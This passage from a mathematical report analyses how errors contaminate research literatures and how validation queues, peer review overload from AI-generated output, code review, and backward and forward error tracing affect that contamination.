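Fields matter for a similar reason. Boguñá and Serrano derived the condition for networks where linked nodes resemble each other, which is that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix must exceed 1. Their matrix groups nodes by number of links, but the same method works for results grouped by field. Each entry is then the mean number of open links from a result in one field to parents in another. For a specialty that builds almost entirely on its own work, the eigenvalue is that specialty's ρ. In the earlier example, a specialty that produces 10% of results takes 20 years to find its errors. Its ρ is 1.2, and about 44% of its results end up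 contaminated, however rare primary errors are.

### When two independent sources meet each need

The balance equation treats every parent as essential. Suppose instead that a result still has m needs, such as a value for a constant or a proof of a lemma, but two independent sources meet each one, and the need fails only if both sources pass on an error. The equation becomes

c = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − (τsc)²)^m

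For small c, the inherited part is now proportional to c² instead of c, which makes it much smaller. In the running example, c falls from 11.3% to 5.03%, barely above the primary error rate. If nobody checks anything (s = 1), c is 55% with single sources and 5.1% with double sources.

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), an earlier version of Viteri and DeDeo's paper, makes the same point about individual arguments. If each step is wrong with probability ε, a single argument with 2k steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k). Two independent arguments with k steps each, either of which is enough, both fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)^k)². With k = 10 and a 1% error rate, these probabilities are 18% and 0.9%.

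Researchers could get most of the benefit without finding a second source for every need. Only needs with a single source count towards ρ, so if nobody checks and ρ is 1.2, finding a second source for a quarter of the needs lowers ρ to 0.9. Contamination is then still high, but it falls when primary errors become less common.

Redundancy helps only if the sources are independent. Two papers that used the same faulty software are in effect one source, so shared ancestors raise contamination here, although they lower it when every parent is essential. Redundancy is also much better at keeping contamination low than at reducing it. Suppose wrong sources always pass on their errors, nobody checks, and primary errors are very rare. With three needs per result, a literature that starts out less than about 39% contaminated becomes almost clean. Above 39%, both sources for a need are wrong so often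 that the contaminated share rises towards 100%. The high-contamination outcome is possible only when τ × s is above about 0.8, so a modest amount of checking prevents it.

### Majority votes on noisy networks

A separate branch of mathematics studies how far a single fact can travel through a network when every link garbles some of what passes through it. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) represents the fact as a 0 or a 1 at the start of the network. Each node in the next layer receives copies from d randomly chosen nodes in the layer before. Every copy flips with probability δ, and the node combines its copies by a fixed rule, such as taking the majority. If the layers widen slowly, there is a sharp threshold for δ, which is 1/6 when each node takes the majority of three copies. Nodes arbitrarily far down still hold some information about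 the original value if δ is below the threshold, and lose all of it if δ is above.

When the nodes in a layer are nearly evenly split, a majority vote of three multiplies the lead of the more common value by 1.5, and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2δ. The lead grows if 1.5 × (1 − 2δ) is above 1, so the threshold for δ is 1/6. John von Neumann got the same number when he studied how to build reliable computers out of unreliable parts. A majority vote isn't much use with only two copies, but Makur and colleagues showed that nodes can alternate between two rules. In one layer they output 1 only if both copies are 1, and in the next they output 1 if either copy is. The threshold is then (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

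*Broadcasting in random recursive dags* (Briend, Devroye and Lugosi, 2023) uses a growing network instead of layers, which are not a very natural picture of research. Each new node picks k earlier nodes at random, however old they are, and adopts the majority value among noisy copies of their values. For k = 3, if copies flip less than 1/6 of the time, the network settles into a stable division with one of the two values clearly ahead. Between 1/6 and 1/3, the values drift towards an even split, but the one slightly ahead is still more likely than not to be the original. Above 1/3, the majority is no better than a coin toss as a guide to the original value.

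They find the stable division by solving a balance equation much like the one above. At a flip rate of 5%, only 1.0% of nodes are on the minority side. By comparison, a primary error rate of 5% in the running example contaminates 11% of results.

The two rates are not directly comparable, since one is per link and the other per result, but they move in opposite directions as parents are added because the models treat a wrong parent differently. In the broadcasting models, a node's other parents can correct for a wrong one, so extra parents help, and the noise threshold approaches 1/2 as their number rises. Extra parents hurt in the contamination model, where one wrong essential parent is enough to spoil a result. Noise in the broadcasting models is also symmetric, so a second flip can undo the first, whereas two errors in research seldom cancel out.

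The broadcasting models describe questions that many studies address independently, such as whether a drug works, better than they describe long chains of derivation. Even on such questions, agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right. In the model of Briend and colleagues, the initial majority value is more likely to win but can still lose, and the network then settles just as firmly on the wrong value.

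### Confidence in proofs with many cross-links

By the chain rule, a long enough proof is likely to contain a mistake, yet mathematicians can be very sure of long proofs. Viteri and DeDeo argue that this is because readers treat a proof as a network of claims rather than a chain. A claim's influence on a distant one fades exponentially along any single path, but the number of paths between them can grow exponentially with distance. If it grows fast enough to make up for the fading, confidence can spread through the whole proof.

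Viteri and DeDeo simulated a reader who starts out slightly inclined to believe each claim and goes over the proof about ten times. Each time the reader revisits a claim, they tend to adjust their belief in it to match their beliefs about most of the claims linked to it, both the ones it depends on and the ones that depend on it. As the reader's error rate per step fell below roughly 10%, average belief jumped from doubt to near certainty. At an error rate of 1%, the reader was more than 99% confident in most of the machine-checked theorems, which is more confident than they were in any single step. Confidence in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached only 94%. Viteri and DeDeo think this is partly because a proof written for humans doesn't mention common lemmas every time it uses them, so fewer hubs connect its different parts.

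Doubt spreads through a proof along the same links as confidence. Its spread is limited because proofs consist of modules, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest, so a reader can be sure of one module while unsure of others. Modules should limit the spread of contamination for the same reason, if few essential links run between them.

But their model describes what readers believe, while the balance equation is about what is true. The simulated reader finds a theorem more credible when the many others that follow from it look right, even though these consequences don't affect whether the theorem is correct. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a flawed theorem may also lead to plenty of reasonable-looking conclusions and so win mathematicians over just as suddenly as a correct one. Flawed proofs might have a different structure that prevents this, but testing that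 would take a database of invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones.

Adding essential links between results raises ρ, and with it the contaminated share. The same links make results seem to support each other in more ways, so readers' confidence can rise along with contamination. This is a reason to be wary of how solid a field feels when its research builds on unvalidated work.

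## Validation as a queue

So far the validation lag has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how much work is waiting. A referee who needs a week to assess a paper may not start on it for six months because other papers came first. If output rises and checking capacity doesn't, the lag grows, and the survival share s grows with it.

### Load and waiting time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from two rates. The arrival rate is the number of new results per month that need checking. The checking capacity is the number checkers could finish per month if they always had work. The load is the arrival rate divided by the checking capacity.

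Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the lag to the backlog:

backlog = arrival rate × mean lag

If 100 results arrive each month and the backlog, including results being checked, averages 600, Little's law gives a mean lag of six months. The law holds for any queue that is stable in the long run, whatever order the checkers work in. It is useful because backlogs are much easier to measure than lags.

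How the lag depends on the load takes a more specific model. The simplest has one checker, results that arrive at random moments, and checks whose length varies randomly (strictly, with an exponential distribution). Then

mean lag = mean checking time / (1 − load)

Waiting and checking together take 5 times as long as the check alone at 80% load, and 20 times as long at 95%. Results wait even though the checker has time to spare on average, because they arrive in bunches and the checker can't use a quiet month to check results that don't exist yet.

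Lags in this model vary exactly as the formula s = L/(A + L) assumes, provided the checker takes results in order of arrival. If one team does all the checking in a specialty, takes 4.8 months per check and is busy 80% of the time, the mean lag is 24 months, as in the running example. The table varies the load and holds the other values fixed, with a primary error rate of 5%.

| Load | Mean lag | ρ | Contaminated share c |
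|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.6 months | 0.34 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 24 months | 0.60 | 11.3% |
| 90% | 48 months | 0.80 | 18.1% |
| 95% | 96 months | 0.96 | 29.3% |
| 98% | 240 months | 1.09 | 42.8% |

A rise in output of only 19% takes the load from 80% to 95% and raises contamination from 11% to 29%. The threshold for runaway contamination is a load of 96%. These figures assume that a check finds every fault, so they are somewhat optimistic.

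One team per specialty is a bad arrangement, though. A field with 1,000 interchangeable checkers would have almost no waiting even at 95% load, because someone would nearly always be free. Long lags in a large field therefore probably mean that its checkers are too specialised to stand in for each other, that it is overloaded, or that nobody is responsible for checking. A large pool also gives little warning of overload, since waits stay short until the load is very close to 100%.

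### When output exceeds capacity

Above 100% load, the lag keeps growing because checkers can never catch up. Suppose capacity is 1.25 times output, a load of 80%, and output then doubles. Checkers can now handle only 125 of every 200 new results. The other 75, or 37.5% of output, join the backlog, which grows each year by nine months' worth of the old output.

In the running example, a wrong result that nobody ever checks has an R of 1.2 instead of 0.6, because its lag is effectively infinite. The change in the average survival share depends on which results the checkers skip.

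The next table compares four orders of checking after output doubles. It assumes that the backlog starts empty, that checks are quick and find every fault, and that the mean parent age stays at 24 months. Like the balance equation, these calculations are original.

| Order of checking | s after 5 years | s after 10 years | ρ after 10 years | ρ eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
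| Random choice from the backlog | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Newest first | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Most used first | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

First come, first served is the fairest order for authors but the worst for contamination. Every result is eventually checked, but the wait keeps growing. Ten years after the doubling, checkers haven't reached any result less than three and three-quarter years old, and 85% of essential parents are younger than that. Choosing at random from the whole backlog only delays crossing the runaway threshold, from nine and a half years to about 18.

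Checkers who always take the newest result check 62.5% of results immediately and never check the rest. This keeps ρ well below 1 because most of the harm from a wrong result comes early.

The last row is for a case in which 10% of results attract half of all later use and the rest share the other half equally. Checking the most used results helps most when checking capacity is very limited. If checkers can handle only a tenth of output, checking a random tenth on release gives a ρ of 1.08, and checking the most used tenth gives 0.60.

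To follow this order, checkers would have to know in advance which results others will use. The integrative replication that Peterson and Panofsky describe comes fairly close to it without anyone planning it, because widely used results get many such tests.

### When authors respond to the overload

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model peer review as a queue with limited capacity. Their central quantity is verification pressure:

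pressure = claims per month × effective cost of a check / checking capacity

Here capacity means the amount of checking effort available per month. Pressure is therefore the load with one refinement, which is that the effective cost is the cost of a check divided by how decisive its evidence is. A long proof may take months to check, but the check settles the matter. Repeating a noisy experiment may cost as much and settle little. You and colleagues assume that reviewers pick papers to verify at random, so that

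share verified = min(1, 1/pressure)

In the doubling example, the pressure is 1.6, and reviewers verify 62.5% of papers. They judge the rest by signals that are quick to check, such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose.

The model's published formula for the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is 1/√(1 + (1 − v)²n), where v is the share verified and n is the variance of the errors in quick judgments divided by the variance in true value. This formula treats every score as a blend of verification and quick judgment. But the model's stated assumption is that reviewers either verify a paper or don't, in which case (1 − v) should not be squared. With v at 62.5% and n at 1, removing the square lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.85, so partial verification protects the scores less than the published formula implies.

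The result about incentives doesn't depend on that formula. An author spends a share e of their effort on getting things right and the rest on polishing the cheap signals. Their payoff is

f(e) + (1 − v)γ(1 − e)

where f is the return on careful work, which diminishes as e rises, and γ is the return on polish when nobody verifies. Authors stop investing in truth altogether when

(1 − v)γ ≥ f′(0)

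that is, when polish pays at least as well as the very first bit of careful work. If γ is twice f′(0), for example, this happens once reviewers verify half of all papers or fewer, at a pressure of 2 or more. The condition does not involve a journal's current reliability, so You and colleagues argue that prestige is no protection. A good reputation may only be a record of low pressure in the past.

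They describe this collapse as the default fate of peer review, because AI multiplies claims and makes polish easier to produce while verification capacity stays the same. The model doesn't support a claim that strong, since some careful work survives even without verification if γ is below f′(0). The model also leaves out the penalty that authors in most fields face when their errors come out later.

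Even a weaker version of the effect matters for contamination. The primary error rate ε is fixed in the balance equation, but if authors become less careful when fewer people check their work, overload raises ε as well as s.

### When reviewers respond too

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) drops the assumptions of fixed capacity and random selection. In its model, the editor chooses how deeply to review each submission, and reviewers decide how much time to give based on how much scientific value they expect that time to establish. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious it is.

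The scope of a paper helps an editor tell stronger researchers from weaker ones as long as weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to produce. When that work becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily. The editor can respond by demanding still broader work from strong researchers, but reviewers have to check that too, and eventually this would take more time than any finite supply of reviewers has. The editor can also make imitation less attractive by giving stronger work less scrutiny than it deserves and weaker work more. Reviewers then establish less per hour, so they volunteer fewer hours.

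Beyond some level of technology in the model, both reviewer time and verified knowledge stop rising and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same progress would never reduce either. The bottleneck arises because editors lose a way to tell which papers deserve attention, not because there are too many papers, since the number of researchers in the model is fixed.

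Achim's conclusion is gloomier than that of You and colleagues in that checking capacity can shrink just when it is needed most, which a queue with a fixed number of checkers leaves out. It is also milder in that researchers' underlying quality doesn't change, the decline can level off, and society may still benefit overall because research takes fewer resources to produce. The remedies overlap. You and colleagues want AI to check evidence instead of predicting reviewers' scores, and Achim finds that reducing the resources needed for verification and improving preliminary screening both increase reviewer time and verified knowledge. Submission fees that depend on scope could also discourage imitation.

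Achim collects figures showing that arrivals are rising. Submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%. If arrivals grew by 20% a year and capacity stayed the same, a queue at 80% of capacity would be overloaded in about 15 months.

The evidence that capacity is shrinking is weaker. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so the number of acceptances must have stayed about the same or risen slightly. Reviewers seem to be failing to keep up with demand rather than withdrawing.

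### A company that tripled its output

Software companies keep much better records of checking than journals do. Programmers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI on output, the paper compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for the general trend.

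By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. That would have pushed a queue running at 80% of capacity far over its limit. But the company kept merging most of its pull requests throughout, because it changed what counted as review. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

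The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after. If each reviewer's capacity were fixed, 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the work would lower the share from 39% to about 19%, which is close to the observed 21%.

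AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance, comparing requests by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size. They drew 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework. The delay may partly reflect complexity that size doesn't capture.

The findings on quality do not suggest that less human review led to worse code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, because reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository.

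He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that reversals miss many defects and that the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes. Reversals are also a problematic basis for estimating contamination because they count only errors that somebody found. If people look less carefully, reversals can stay flat while undetected errors accumulate. People do tend to notice serious bugs in running software, so a large hidden rise is less likely here than in a literature where nobody runs anything. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch. The data can't separate these explanations, and they come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

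### Open-source projects

Volunteer projects can't order anyone to review faster, and strangers can add to their queues. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this problem at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine where open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted twelve in under three hours. Lamb writes that most new pull requests almost certainly came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human review before submission, and took less effort to create than to review.

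DataFusion limited outside contributors to three open pull requests at a time and began closing neglected ones more quickly. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, describes similar limits elsewhere and notes that they keep demands on reviewers' time manageable by shifting the waiting and friction onto contributors. DataFusion's measures haven't been enough, since the number of open pull requests was still rising on 1 December.

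A second queue at the same project, for automated tests of new code, was easier to fix. In the autumn, tests sometimes took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers cut the wait to minutes by moving the tests to the contributors' own computing allowances. Unlike the attention of people who understand the system, computing capacity can grow with the number of contributors. Lamb also reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes only because a coding agent has approved them, which clears the review queue without necessarily checking anything.

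Human review has also thinned in leading open-source AI projects on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that these projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Comments per line are an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because a reviewer can read code closely and have nothing to say. The paper proposes a different check, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people can't, development that depends on the work stops until they can.

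### The mathlib queue

Lean checks the proofs submitted to its main library, mathlib, so human reviewers only have to judge whether a submission is general enough, fits the rest of the library and is worth including. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a backlog of about 300 pull requests and a median wait of about two weeks, and describes review as the main constraint on the library's growth. If the mean wait were also two weeks, Little's law would imply that about 150 pull requests pass through the queue each week.

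The mean is probably longer, because some submissions wait for months. On 13 May 2026, the entries at the top of mathlib's public review queue had spent between 18 and 112 days in review. The one that had waited longest was a proof of the pentagonal number theorem, a classical result about infinite products. Reviewers also do not work strictly in order of arrival, since mathlib's dashboard has separate lists for easy submissions, newcomers' work and technical debt.

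Mathlib has little review capacity for a library with 650 contributors. According to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib*, it had 53 reviewers in October 2025, and only 26 of them could accept a contribution. The shortage predates the current wave of AI proofs. Commelin's *PSA* told the community about a queue crisis in July 2022. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* set a target of answering 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026, with help from a professional editorial team.

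This backlog does not raise s the way a backlog of published papers does, because reviewers check a submission before others can use it through the library. An overloaded queue therefore delays good work, including later submissions that depend on one still waiting, rather than letting bad work spread. Pressure to avoid that delay could make review less effective as a safeguard, since mathematicians can build on unreviewed proofs outside the library. Lean still guarantees the logic of those proofs, but perhaps nobody has confirmed that the definitions mean what readers think they mean.

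AI reviewers are the obvious way to add capacity, although a Codex agent that Xie and colleagues tested recognised only 12% of the submissions that weren't ready. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, is trying AI review on a separate library called Tau Ceti. It says that mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every submission against public criteria before it goes in. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing to formalise everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

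## Checks that trace errors back to their source

Researchers who check a result before building on it may also check the work it rests on, and a fault several steps back discredits everything in between. A queue model leaves this out because it treats each check as a separate job. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues model this kind of checking with a cumulative knowledge process, in which a network grows one result at a time. Each new result has exactly one parent, so the network is a tree, and a wrong parent always makes its dependants wrong (m = 1 and τ = 1 in the notation used so far).

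Each new result goes through five steps:

1. Its authors choose a parent from the results that nobody has shown to be false. The chance of choosing a given result is proportional to one plus the number of its dependants that are still in good standing, so popular results attract more use.
2. The new result joins the tree below that parent.
3. With probability ε, the new result has a primary error.
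4. With probability p, the authors run a check. They look at their own work, then at its parent, then at the parent's parent, and so on for up to k ancestors. They stop at the first result that has a mistake of its own or that is already publicly false.
5. If they find one, everyone learns that it is false, along with the new result and all the results on the path between them. Nobody builds on any of these again.

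For example, in a short run with k = 2, result 1 is sound. Result 2 builds on it without a check and has an error. Results 3 and 4 both build on result 2, again without a check. Result 2 is now the most likely parent for the next result, with a 3 in 7 chance, but result 5 builds on result 3 instead, also without a check.

Result 6 builds on result 5. Its check covers results 6, 5 and 3, stopping one step short of result 2, and finds no mistake because none of the three introduced one. Result 7 then builds on result 3, and its check reaches result 2, so results 2, 3 and 7 are now publicly false.

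Results 4, 5 and 6 are also false, but nobody knows it yet. Result 4 forms one fragment, and results 5 and 6 form another. The top result of each fragment has a discredited parent, so a later check that climbs far enough will expose it. Each successful check removes the top of a fragment and may split the rest into smaller pieces, while new results keep extending the pieces from below.

### Whether a single error dies out

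The simplest case starts the tree from one wrong result and assumes that nobody makes new mistakes. Every later result then inherits the original error, and the question is whether checks eventually expose all of these wrong results. An error "can survive" if there is some chance that its undetected descendants never run out.

| Chance of a check (p) | Depth of a check (k) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
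| At least 6/7 | 5 or more | The error always dies out |
| At most 1/4 | Any, even unlimited | The error can survive |
| Anything below 1 | 2 | The error can survive |
| Between 1/4 and 6/7 | 5 or more | Unknown |
| Above 1/4 | 3 or 4 | Unknown |

These figures come from the current version of the paper, which corrects several errors that readers found in the proofs. Anna Brandenberger, the first author of the model's main extension, is among those thanked for spotting mistakes. The model assumes that errors are found in roughly this way, by researchers who check earlier work as they build on it.

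The proof that errors die out gives every undetected false result a score. The score doubles with each step down from the top of its fragment, because deep results are harder for a check to expose, and it is also proportional to the result's chance of attracting new work. When a check exposes the top of a fragment, everything below moves up at least one step, so the fragment's total score falls by more than half. When a new result joins without a successful check, the score rises. In a fragment with at least k results, the average change per new result is at most

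(S/D) × [3 − p(2k − 3)/2]

where S is the fragment's score and D is the combined weight of its results in the choice of parent. The 3 comes from the new result and its parent's extra popularity. The other term comes from checks that start close enough to the top to expose it. The score falls on average if p(2k − 3) is above 6. At a depth of 5 this requires p to be above 6/7, and at a depth of 4 it would require p to be above 6/5, which is impossible. (The theorem also covers p = 6/7 exactly, because the bound has some slack.)

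In fragments with fewer than k results, every check reaches the top, so extra depth doesn't help. The proof still needs a p of 6/7 there, because otherwise very small fragments could grow faster than checks remove them. A score that can't go below zero, falls on average and changes by at least 1 each time can only settle at zero, which means no undetected false results are left.

This method of proof requires 6/7, which is probably not the real threshold. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that in the one-error, one-parent case, more frequent or deeper checks can never turn an error that dies out into one that survives. Each depth therefore has a single critical value of p, which lies between 1/4 and 6/7 for depths of 5 or more.

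Checks of depth 2 fail even if almost everyone does them, because researchers mostly build on and check recent papers and rarely return to the old paper at the top of a fragment. Suppose the top has only one dependant. A check of depth 2 can then expose the top only if it starts from a new result built directly on it. A check that starts lower down stops before it reaches the top's discredited parent. As the fragment grows, the top attracts a shrinking share of new work. The chance that the fragment reaches n results before anyone builds directly on its top again is roughly proportional to 1/n, which falls so slowly that the fragment's average size when someone does so is infinite. By then the fragment contains many places with the same structure, each of which can start a fragment of its own.

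The argument is simpler when p is at most 1/4. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues count the fragments and the results at the ends of their branches. More than half of new results attach somewhere other than the end of a branch, and so create a new end. A check lowers the count by at most two, so on average the count grows by more than 1/2 − 2p per new result. This bound doesn't depend on how far back the checks go, so even tracing work back to the beginning can't eliminate errors if too few authors do it.

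Errors that survive may still stay small relative to the literature. If p is at least 12/(2k − 3), the largest undetected fragment grows no faster than about t^0.55, where t is the number of results so far, so its share of the literature shrinks toward zero. However, the bound also has a constant factor that grows very quickly with k. If 10% of authors check (p = 0.1), the theorem requires a depth k of at least 62, and the bound is then larger than the entire literature until there are about 10^26 results.

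### When researchers keep making new errors

With new errors arriving all the time, the best that checks can do is to make sure that each one eventually dies out. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that this happens for any ε below 1 if checks are frequent and deep enough. For depths of 5 or more, their condition works out as

p > (6 − 2ε)/(7 − 3ε)

(The simplified threshold printed in the paper is slightly different and doesn't follow from the condition.) With a primary error rate of 5%, p has to be above 86.1%, compared with 85.7% when nobody makes new mistakes. At an error rate of 50%, it has to be above 91%. The amount of checking that guarantees elimination therefore depends very little on how careful researchers are.

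Under the same condition, the expected number of undetected false results is at most ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε) times the expected number of true ones. With ε at 5% and p at 90%, this is about one undetected false result for every 190 true ones. No analysis could improve this bound by more than a constant factor, because there has been no time to check the newest errors.

The factor 1 − p makes the result too optimistic. It arises because the model assumes that authors who check also check their own new result and always find any mistake in it. Authors have trouble seeing their own mistakes, and if they always missed them, the false share would be at least of order ε no matter how many authors checked.

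In the other direction, errors can survive with one parent per result if p is below 1/(7 − 6ε), or about 15% at an error rate of 5%. Brandenberger and colleagues add that errors can survive whenever p is below ε, which covers more values of p than the first condition if more than a sixth of new results have errors. They count the false results at the tops of fragments, including new errors. A new error that nobody checks adds one, with probability ε(1 − p). A check by authors whose own new result has no error removes at most one, with probability (1 − ε)p. The difference is ε − p, so if p is below ε, new errors add to the count faster than checks can reduce it.

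An error can survive in this sense without causing runaway contamination. With one parent per result, ρ equals the survival share s and can't exceed 1, even when an error's descendants go on forever. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open whether false results can take over all but a vanishing share of results at any non-trivial values of p, k and ε.

### Several parents and other complications

Brandenberger and colleagues allow a result to have several parents, and they also allow other rules for choosing them. For example, authors may pick among earlier results with equal probability, or popularity may matter more or less than in the original model. Errors still die out if checks are frequent and deep enough, provided each extra dependant adds only a limited amount to a result's chance of attracting more. If that chance grows as the cube of the number of dependants or faster, errors can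 survive regardless of the checks.

When there are several parents, a check might follow a single random line of ancestors or search outwards from each parent in turn. The proofs that errors die out cover only checks that search from each parent, with probability p for each. The table gives sufficient conditions, worked out from their formula, for eliminating a single error under the original popularity rule.

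| Parents per result | Depth | Chance of checking each parent | Maximum mean number of parents checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 86% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 79% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 71% | 3.5 |

The depth of 4 in the top row is consistent with the depth of 5 above, because Brandenberger and colleagues let a check detect the top of a fragment on reaching it, while a check in the original model has to go one step further, to the discredited parent.

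More parents seem to help in the checking model, although they raise contamination in the balance equation, which fixes the chance that a wrong parent is still undetected. In the checking model, errors can enter through more parents, but checkers also have more routes to them. Part of the benefit comes from extra work, since authors with five parents check up to four times as many of them as authors with one (last column). If researchers keep making new errors, the proof no longer shows any benefit from extra parents.

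Simulations by Brandenberger and colleagues are consistent with the table. Each run started with a wrong result and a chain of 24 others that inherited its error, then added 2,000 results with one, two or five parents each. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each combination of p and k, both with no new errors and with an error rate of 25%. In both cases, there was a visible boundary between combinations where the error died out and those where it lasted, and the error died out over a wider range with five parents than with one. An error that lasted for 2,000 results might still have died out later. These simulations also applied p to each parent separately.

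If a checker who reaches an error recognises it only with probability p_e, the product p × p_e has to meet the threshold that p met before. For a single error with one parent per result, that product must be at least 6/7. Even if every author checked, they would have to recognise at least 6/7 (about 86%) of the errors they reached. This assumes that a checker is no more likely to miss an error because the previous checker missed it.

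The last extension adds an adversary, who contributes a share q of all results. The adversary chooses up to r parents for each result, decides whether it has an error, and never checks earlier work. Brandenberger and colleagues state that errors still die out if q is small enough. This looks doubtful, because an adversary could add one wrong result and then use every later turn to extend a single chain below it. Checks go back only k steps, so a check that starts far down the chain finds nothing. The chain can shrink only from the top, where new results seldom attach once the literature is large. With q at 1%, k at 5 and 10,000 results in the literature, the chain would grow several times as fast as checks shorten it, and the gap would widen as the literature grew. The proof seems to go wrong by not dividing the benefit of ordinary checks by the size of the literature, which is necessary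 when comparing them with an adversary who can attach results anywhere. This objection is original to this report. The results for honest errors don't depend on this step.

### How realistic the checks are

The most generous assumption may be that a check never condemns a true result, since replications of sound results sometimes fail. With p at 6/7 and k at 5, a full check examines six results. If checkers wrongly condemned 1% of the sound results they examined, about 5% of new results would set off a false alarm, which is as many as have a real primary error in the running example. False alarms would also spread as errors do, because later checks would condemn any result whose parent was publicly false. A field that checked this much could discard a lot of good work.

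Checking at this rate also takes a lot of work. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that each new result adds a limited amount of checking, however large the literature becomes. But with p at 6/7 and k at 5, authors check about five results for every one they produce. With three parents per result and a depth of 3, each new result has up to 39 ancestors within range. A 75% chance of checking each parent then means up to 29 checks per new result, though shared ancestors would reduce this number. The model also assumes that checking effort grows in step with output, so it leaves out the queues that form when capacity is fixed.

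The model measures time by the number of results added, so a field that worked ten times as fast would follow the same course in a tenth of the time. The validation lag L therefore has no direct counterpart, and the number of results others add before a check reaches the error matters instead. The model also assumes that authors finish checking a new result before anyone else can build on it, and that everyone abandons a false result as soon as someone exposes it. Neither assumption holds for published papers, which researchers continue to cite after retraction.

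Finally, the model assumes that exposing a false result has no effect on its other descendants. In the short run above, the researchers who produced result 7 discovered that result 2 was wrong, but nobody told those who produced result 4. Brandenberger and colleagues defend this assumption. They argue that someone who finds an error may tell its author and those who wrote the few other papers they checked, but will probably lack the time or means to contact everyone who relied on it, and no central agency does so for them.

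This assumption matters a great deal. If exposing a result immediately exposed all its descendants too, a single error would die out with certainty at any p above zero, even if authors checked only their direct parent. Under the original popularity rule, a result's share of new dependants falls slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of results, so new work keeps building on the faulty result until someone checks it. The mean number of results affected before then is still infinite at a depth of 1, but finite at a depth of 2. (These calculations are original to this report.) Immediately exposing all descendants could therefore replace most of the checking that the theorems require.

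### Notifying the people who built on an error

Epidemiologists call this step contact tracing. From an infected person, they can trace backwards to whoever infected that person, or forwards to the people that person infected. The checks in the cumulative knowledge process only trace backwards. Tracing forwards would mean notifying every researcher whose work depends on the faulty result.

Real tracing misses some contacts and reaches others late. Barlow (2022), in *A branching process with contact tracing*, calculates how many missed contacts and how much delay a programme can have and still control an epidemic. Each infected person infects R others on average. Testers find an infected person with some probability, but only b generations after the infection. They then try to trace that person's links in both directions, and succeed with probability α for each link. Tracing continues from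 every infected person they reach.

The traceable links join people into clusters, and finding anyone in a cluster removes all of it. The epidemic continues only through people whose link to their infector is untraceable, because they start new clusters that the tracers can't reach from the old one. It is certain to end if each cluster starts at most one new cluster on average. When testers eventually find every infected person, and b is at least 1, this condition is

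R(1 − α) × [1 + Rα + (Rα)² + … + (Rα)^(b−1)] ≤ 1

The table gives the share of links that tracers need to follow successfully.

| Generations before discovery | R = 1.25 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 92% |

In research, a delay of two generations would mean that a wrong result is discovered only after others have built on it and still others have built on their work. Barlow shows that for long delays, the tolerable share of missed links shrinks in proportion to R^(−b). With an R of 2, each extra generation of delay roughly halves that share. So tracing dependants can make up for slow discovery only if the records of which work depends on which are nearly complete.

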